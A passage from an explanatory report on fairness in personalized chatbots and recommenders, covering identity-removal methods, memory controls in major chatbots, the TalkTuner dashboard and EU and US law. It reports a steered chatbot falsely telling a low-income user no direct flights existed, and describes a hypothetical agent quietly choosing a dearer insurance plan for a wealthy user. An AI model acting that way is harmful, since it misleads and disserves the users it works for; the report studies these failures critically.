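A developer can instead train the model on identity-swapped pairs, which are copies of a request that differ only in who seems to be asking. The model learns to give both copies the same good answer. Later training can clearly reduce stereotyping, as it did at OpenAI. But this approach requires many examples, a lot of computing and access to the model's weights, and a company that rents a model usually lacks that access. Pairs that differ only in names may not fix unfairness triggered by dialect. If the pairs include requests where identity matters, such as a question about religious headwear at work, the model may also learn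 to ignore relevant facts.

### Removing identity from the request

Another option is to edit the request before the model answers it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Find every statement of identity in the request, and have a language model judge whether the correct answer depends on it.
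2. Remove the irrelevant statements and answer the edited request.
3. If desired, adapt the style of the answer to the user, then check that the meaning has not changed. If it has, give the unadapted answer.

For example, the first two steps would turn "I am a PhD student. Which planet is largest?" into "Which planet is largest?"

The researchers tested the first two steps on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B with 18 identities, such as "a high school student" or "a Muslim". They measured how many percentage points each identity's score was from the average.

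| Test | Average distance before | Average distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 1.09 | 0.25 | 77% |
| Hard general knowledge | 1.79 | 0.20 | 89% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.14 | 73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.24 | 57% |

One model, gpt-oss, accounts for most of the 89% reduction. Its distance on general knowledge fell from 4.48 to 0.25, while the other two models' distances fell by 53% and 63%. A plain instruction to ignore identity was less reliable. It reduced the differences by 11%, 73% and 10% on the first three tests but increased them by 32% on the fourth.

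The editing barely reduced accuracy. Llama's scores stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its scores on requests that never mentioned an identity. Two of the researchers checked 500 edited requests and approved 98.8% of them. In one error, the program removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept the user's statement that they worked full time, because the question was about working hours.

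The third step also worked in a small test. Answers for a high school student and someone with a PhD differed in reading level but stayed about equally accurate. A simple instruction to adapt the style had made accuracy less equal on two of the three tests.

The method adds at least one extra model call to each request, and it removes only what users state outright. It leaves in dialect, past conversations and hints such as "my old job always took care of this stuff". Zhang and colleagues did not test large commercial models, and the answers to their questions rarely depended on the user. Dana's choice of insurance does depend on her health and employment, so the program should remove far less for advice like that.

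### A conversational recommender that improves variety

A system can have "fair" in its name without treating users more equally. *Why Multi-Interest Fairness Matters* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFairCRS, a conversational recommender. It builds several representations of a user's interests from the items mentioned in past conversations and from related facts, words and reviews, then combines them to choose items and write replies.

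On a set of conversations about films, the system's ten recommendations included the right film 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the best earlier system. It also spread its recommendations over more films. Its Gini index, which measures how unequally recommendations are shared among items, was 0.750, compared with 0.796 for the most even of the earlier systems.

These results show more variety and less dependence on popular items, which may help film-makers and people with unusual tastes. Zheng and colleagues did not compare groups of users, so the results do not show greater fairness between users. The researchers cite FairCRS, a 2024 system, as one designed to improve recommendations for different user groups.

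### Measuring a gap without holding protected data

Most of these corrections require the operator to know which group each user belongs to. Training an adversary requires users' genders, and re-ranking requires each user's group whenever it produces new lists. Yet privacy rules discourage companies from holding such data. The GDPR, for instance, generally forbids processing data about race, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company that complies by not collecting this data cannot tell whether it serves those groups worse. It has three main ways to address this problem.

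One way to learn users' gender or age is to ask for volunteers. Their answers are usually more accurate than guesses, but volunteers may differ from other users, and few may come forward. Boratto and colleagues were left with only 268 people from a well-known dataset of music listeners after removing those who had not given both a gender and a plausible age or had listened to too few artists. Such data is so scarce that researchers often reuse the same datasets. Vassøy and Langseth counted 27 studies of fairness to users that relied on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. People can also lie about themselves. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could create fake profiles with chosen genders to make a system less fair.

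The company can also estimate membership from proxies. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites research that inferred gender from ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed theirs. Errors in these estimates mix the groups together and usually hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups of equal size have true scores of 0.60 and 0.45, and the estimates are right for 72% of each group, about as often as the classifier for music listeners. The measured scores are

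estimated group 1: 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.558

estimated group 2: 0.28 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.492

so the audit finds a gap of 0.066 instead of 0.15. With known error rates, the auditor can correct for this by dividing by 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, which gives 0.15 again.

The errors are often related to how well the system serves people, although that correction assumes they are not. For example, a woman whose tastes are typical of women in the data may be easier to identify and to serve than one whose tastes are not. Estimation also produces sensitive inferences that users may object to, so the auditor should keep the estimates away from the recommender and delete them after calculating the averages.

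The third option is to invent users, as counterfactual tests do. This requires no real person's protected data and can be done before release, but the invented users may be caricatures. Rotar and colleagues attached "her" to real histories, which shows what the word changes but not whether women's own histories lead to worse recommendations.

The methods work best together. A few hundred volunteers can show how often the proxy estimates are wrong in each group, and tests with invented users can check each new version before its release.

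### Checking a correction after an update

A correction can wear off as the system learns from new data. When Yoo and colleagues updated their recommenders over a series of periods without the fairness term, the gap stayed high or grew, even as average quality improved. Retraining on all the data also tended to leave a larger gap than the original model's. The gap stayed low when they included the term in every update.

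The operator should repeat the audit after each update, using both the system's recent choices and a fixed set of test requests. It should record the quality of service for each group separately, since the gap between groups may have shrunk only because one is now served worse. If the correction hides a user attribute, the operator should train a new classifier to check whether the attribute can still be detected. After replacing a chatbot's underlying model, the operator should rerun all the tests, because the same instruction can improve one model's results and worsen another's.

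The last check is whether the correction has removed personalization that users want. Some differences between groups reflect real preferences, and a vector that reveals nothing about gender may lose some of those preferences. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) tries to avoid this by also giving the adversary data on whether the user actually chose the item. The recommender then has to hide only the information about gender that does not help predict people's choices. This protects genuine tastes, but also any habits that the system's earlier recommendations created.

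An auditor can test for lost personalization by comparing pairs of requests. If Dana's stated age changes and everything relevant to her insurance stays the same, the site should recommend the same plans. If she says she now needs regular visits to a specialist, the plans should change. The auditor should run both tests before and after the correction. The auditor should also show a sample of users from each group the two sets of recommendations, unlabeled, and ask which they prefer.

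## What users must be told and allowed to control

Operators can fix only the problems they find. Users can catch some problems themselves if they know what the system has assumed about them and can change it, as Kobsa urged in 1993. Chatbot companies now offer several controls of this kind, and the law requires some disclosures, but both work better for stored facts than for inferences.

### Four kinds of control

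The table shows what four chatbots offered in 2026.

| Control | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View and delete memories | A summary, plus individual saved memories | A full list, by topic | Saved information | Saved memories, one at a time or all at once |
| Switch personalization off | For the account or a temporary chat | Pause or reset memory, or use an incognito chat | For one chat, or by disconnecting apps | Stop saving memories |
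| Correct an entry | Edit the summary, or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic, or tell Claude | Edit saved information | Edit or delete the memory |
| Limit use by purpose | Separate memory for a project; switches for ads | Separate memory for each project; sensitive topics off by default | Choose which Google apps to connect | Switches for ads and for sharing with other Microsoft products |

Deleting a single fact can take several steps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, then remove it from archived chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which keeps the source but reduces future references to it. If Dana chose this for the note about her tight budget, ChatGPT might stop mentioning her budget but still favour cheap plans. An auditor could check by comparing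 the plans ChatGPT suggests before and after she chooses the option.

Google explained in March 2026 that users who want to delete something Gemini learned from a connected app must both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either source can supply the fact again. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the list of topics as complete, but deleting a chat leaves the memories from it in place.

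Switching memory off also has different effects in different products. If a ChatGPT user switches memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create memories from any chats still in the history. Claude does not create memories from conversations held while memory was paused. Microsoft says Copilot keeps its old memories until the user deletes them.

Gemini users can also regenerate a reply by selecting "Try without personalization". They can compare the two replies to see how personalization may have affected the first, although the replies may also differ by chance and the new one can still draw on earlier parts of the same chat.

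Users can correct only what the system has recorded. ChatGPT sometimes lists the past chats, memories or e-mails that contributed to a reply, and users can mark one as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. None of the four companies' instructions describes a way to see or change what the model infers while writing a reply.

Some companies also limit what the system stores. According to Microsoft, Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, race, religion or politics. The first time it declines to save such information, it shows a notice that lets the user allow these topics. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. Income is on neither list, so these rules might not stop Claude from noting that Dana is short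 of money.

Most limits on how systems use personal information apply to a project, an app or an ad system rather than to a particular purpose. Dana can keep her medical questions in a separate project, but if she tells a chatbot to use her illness for questions about medicines and never for job applications, she can't be sure that a setting enforces this.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes one switch for personalized ads and another for using past chats and memory to choose them. Users who turn both off still see ads based on the current conversation. People on the free plan can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, while people on more expensive plans see no ads. Users who cannot afford to pay must therefore accept a more limited service to avoid ads.

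### How many people use these controls

The companies' instructions give no usage figures, and there is little independent evidence. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Only 14% knew that they could stop companies from training models on their data, and 76% were unsure. Opting out of training is a different control from memory, and the survey dates from mid-2024, but people who do not know about one privacy setting may well not know about others.

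People who know that a chatbot has memory often leave it on. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study, only two participants turned memory off, each during one task, and both were unsure what would happen. Seven participants, including one of those two, gave reasons for keeping it on, such as not having to repeat instructions. Leaving memory on can therefore be a deliberate choice, and doesn't always mean that the user is unaware of it.

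Privacy tools may work better when they are placed inside the chatbot. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that a privacy panel there had made them think more about what they shared. They were describing their intentions at the end of a study about privacy, so the effect might not last.

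Users need controls over what a system remembers even if they never ask it to remember anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had initiated 95% of 7,051 memory updates, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues had reported. A user who never opens the settings may not know that there are memories to control.

### TalkTuner, a dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented TalkTuner, a control for the inferences that memory pages leave out. It showed users what a chatbot appeared to have inferred about their age, gender, education and socio-economic status, with a confidence percentage for each. It updated these inferences during the conversation and let users change them.

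TalkTuner used Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model whose activations the researchers could read and alter. They trained probes on 13,900 invented conversations, written by GPT-3.5 and the Llama model. One set of probes read the user's traits for display. Another set, the control probes, supplied directions for changing the activations:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

N sets the strength of the change. In the earlier example with two activations, Dana's message set them to 1.2 and −0.4, and the probe scored 1.00 for low income and 0.04 for high income. If the direction for high income is (0.6, 0.8) and N is 1, the activations become 1.8 and 0.4. The same probe then scores 0.50 for low income and 0.86 for high income, and the model writes its reply from the altered activations.

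To test the controls, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait and generated two answers to each, with the trait set to opposite values. They then used GPT-4 to try to match each answer to the right kind of user.

| Trait | Correct with reading probes | Correct with control probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 87% | 100% |
| Socio-economic status | 93% | 97% |

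Guessing would be right about half the time, so the controls clearly changed the answers. This is stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy at reading traits, which a classifier using only the users' words nearly matched. Still, the controls applied a strong push (N = 8) in ten of the model's layers. The results show that the model can treat users differently along these directions, but not how much it does so in ordinary conversations.

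Some effects were serious. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socio-economic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who believed this would not have known that an option was missing.

### What TalkTuner's users found

Nineteen people used the chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise routine. They used an ordinary chat window, then one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. After six turns, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women.

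Participants wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.0), and were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. Nearly half found biased responses by changing their settings. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his status to low, and received an eight-day plan.

The controls also showed why letting users correct the system does not fully fix the problem. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". She could get better answers only by misdescribing herself, and women who never changed the setting would keep getting the worse ones. The discovery would be most useful to a developer who could fix the default.

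Removing every gender difference would not have satisfied everyone either. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had misjudged his gender, and he would have welcomed stereotypical suggestions for men. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and one pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to mark themselves as "low".

Most participants were students or researchers, and nine had doctoral degrees, so they were probably more comfortable with such a tool than most people. The study measured what they liked and noticed, not whether they made better choices.

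### Later tools

Monteiro and colleagues built a similar tool for inferences drawn from people's own ChatGPT histories. It linked each inference to the messages behind it. Some participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, including one whose single request had been mistaken for a habit. Others accepted accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who could use them.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they expected. Telling users in advance what a system might infer could therefore reduce discomfort. But it would not make the inference more appropriate, so a company should not treat the absence of complaints as permission.

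In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) used a model's activations to predict the personality of a chatbot that the user was designing, and showed the user the predictions. Without the display, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The display increased their trust, which is a benefit only if the predictions are right.

A newer approach lets users set a standing rule instead of making repeated corrections. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 people who had wanted a chatbot to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories. One category is emotionally vulnerable experiences, which legal lists of sensitive data tend to omit. Their tool, FENCE, lets users choose once which categories to keep out of memory. When a later conversation touches on one of them, the chatbot can still use the information in its answer, but nothing from that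 conversation enters memory unless the user makes an exception.

Fifteen people compared FENCE with deleting memories afterwards and described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy. All of them had previously wanted a chatbot not to keep something, so they were likely to appreciate it. Blocking the whole conversation can also exclude useful details, since a chat about Dana's illness might contain the name of the doctor she wants her insurance to cover.

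*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) supports a simpler boundary, which is to limit memory to a project. The study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work found a preference for this over memory about the person. Seventeen already knew that ChatGPT personalized its replies, and several participants found memories that were outdated or came from one-off conversations.

### Seeing data and contesting decisions

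Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their data and to learn why a company processes it, who receives it and, if the company did not get it from them, where it came from. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the company must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a refused phone contract that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula. It must explain how it used the person's data in terms the person can understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data, which is what a counterfactual test measures.

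Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

A refused loan is a clear example. A list of three insurance plans is less clear, because the user makes the final choice. In 2023, the court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. One could argue by analogy that hiding 37 plans from a user who never learns about them is also such a decision, but the judgment did not concern recommendations.

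### Explaining a ranking and refusing profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. They must include the most significant criteria, why those criteria matter, and any options for changing the parameters. Under Article 38, as summarized in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this requirement also lets users of these services refuse ads based on profiling.

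These duties give users general information. Article 27 would tell Dana that a marketplace ranks products by price, past purchases and popularity, but not that it has inferred that she is poor. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) criticized the draft law because the term "main parameter" was unclear and most internal settings would mean little to users. It noted that a feed of posts can be shown chronologically, but a music or shopping service has no such natural alternative. It suggested an option that personalizes only from choices users make explicitly, which would suit someone who wants relevant results without having their behavior tracked.

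A user's choice of feed also has to persist. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the feeds that aren't based on profiling easier to reach, and to stop resetting Dutch users' choice when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead to significantly harmful decisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

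Pushing a payday loan on someone who is about to be evicted could meet these conditions, even if the company did not intend the harm. Most unfair personalization would not, because it does too little harm to each person, even if it affects millions.

### Disclosing personalized prices

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from a study of companies that help retailers set individual prices. The study created no new duties, but it found that these companies could use data such as location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results, without changing any prices.

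Since November 2025, New York law has required any business that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law exempts insurers, among others, and carries penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. EU consumer law has required a similar notice for online sales since 2022. Neither law requires businesses to tell customers whether they are paying more or less than others. The notices may not change much, since labels had only a weak effect on whether readers chose sponsored books.

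The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could go further. In 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on practices including personalization that exploits consumers' weaknesses, and it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and member states must approve any proposal before it binds companies.

### An agent that chooses a dearer plan

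Suppose Robert, the wealthy consultant, asks his own AI agent to find him health insurance. The agent reads his tax return in his inbox and picks plan E, although plan D offers the same cover for $90 a month less. Both insurers charge everyone the same price, and neither has paid the agent's developer. Robert loses $1,080 a year. If EU law or New York's law applied to him, the result would be:

| Rule | Does it reach the agent? | Reason |
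|---|---|---|
| Access to data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes, in part | He can request his stored data, but the inference may have left no record |
| Automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Perhaps | The agent would have to buy the plan without asking him, and the effect would have to be significant |
| Rankings and profiling (Digital Services Act) | Probably not | The agent is not an online platform |
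| Exploiting vulnerability (AI Act, Article 5) | Almost certainly not | Wealth is not a vulnerability, and the loss is small for him |
| Price disclosure (New York and EU) | No | Nobody personalized a price |

The Digital Services Act doesn't apply to Robert's agent because the agent falls outside its definition of a recommender system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes that definition, which covers a system "used by an online platform to suggest in its online interface" particular information. An online platform hosts material from others and makes it public, whereas Robert's agent works for him alone. If the agent searches a very large marketplace, the marketplace must offer a ranking that isn't based on profiling, but the agent can still choose the more expensive plan from it.

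The GDPR offers a better argument, because it lets companies use data only for the purposes they specified or compatible ones. Robert could say that he gave the agent his inbox to manage his mail, not to estimate how much he could spend. The developer could reply that Robert had agreed to "personalized assistance". The outcome would depend on how clearly the developer had described that purpose, so auditors have good reason to read the consent screen.

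Consumer law may also help if the developer advertised that its agent finds the best deal, since that claim would be misleading if the agent regularly overspent for wealthy users. The FTC could pursue a similar case in the United States. Equality law is less likely to help. It applied to Facebook's job advertisements because they divided people by sex, but the EU's equality directives do not cover wealth, so Robert would have a claim only if the agent's treatment of wealthy people also put a protected group at a disadvantage.

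Robert would probably never complain, because plan E is a good plan and he never saw plan D. Most of these rules are written for cases where a seller or platform treats the buyer unfairly, and they give the buyer information about it, but here the buyer's own assistant makes the choice. Requiring developers to test for such gaps would protect him better than another notice.

### Respecting choice or shifting the work

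The best argument for user control is that no default can suit everyone, because people want different things from the same facts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude does not remember by default, though some users will want Claude to consider it whenever they ask for recipes.

The argument against relying on control is that it leaves users to fix the system's mistakes. Xu and colleagues conclude that shared policies should govern what AI does not remember, rather than leaving each person to clean up afterwards. Control can also create inequality. Suppose a bad inference costs each of 200 users $100 a year, and half of them are confident with settings. A new switch prevents the loss for anyone who uses it, which 30 of the confident users and 5 of the others do. The average loss falls to $70 among the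 confident users and $95 among the rest. Nobody is worse off, but the two groups' average losses, which had been equal, now differ by $25.

Confident people may not benefit most. Grosse and Ebert found that neither education nor self-rated skill with technology significantly predicted who regularly removed sensitive details before using a chatbot. Concern about privacy did predict it at work. The study relied on self-reports about one habit and did not involve memory settings, but it suggests that worried users may protect themselves more than skilled ones do.

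User control is therefore a reasonable way to handle tastes, where users notice mistakes and can easily fix them, but it works poorly for hidden options because people cannot correct a choice they never saw. For insurance, jobs and credit, the protective setting should be the default, and the system should ask before using a sensitive fact for a new purpose. Robert's agent could ask once whether it may use his tax return when it shops for him, and choose the cheaper of two otherwise equal plans whatever he answers.
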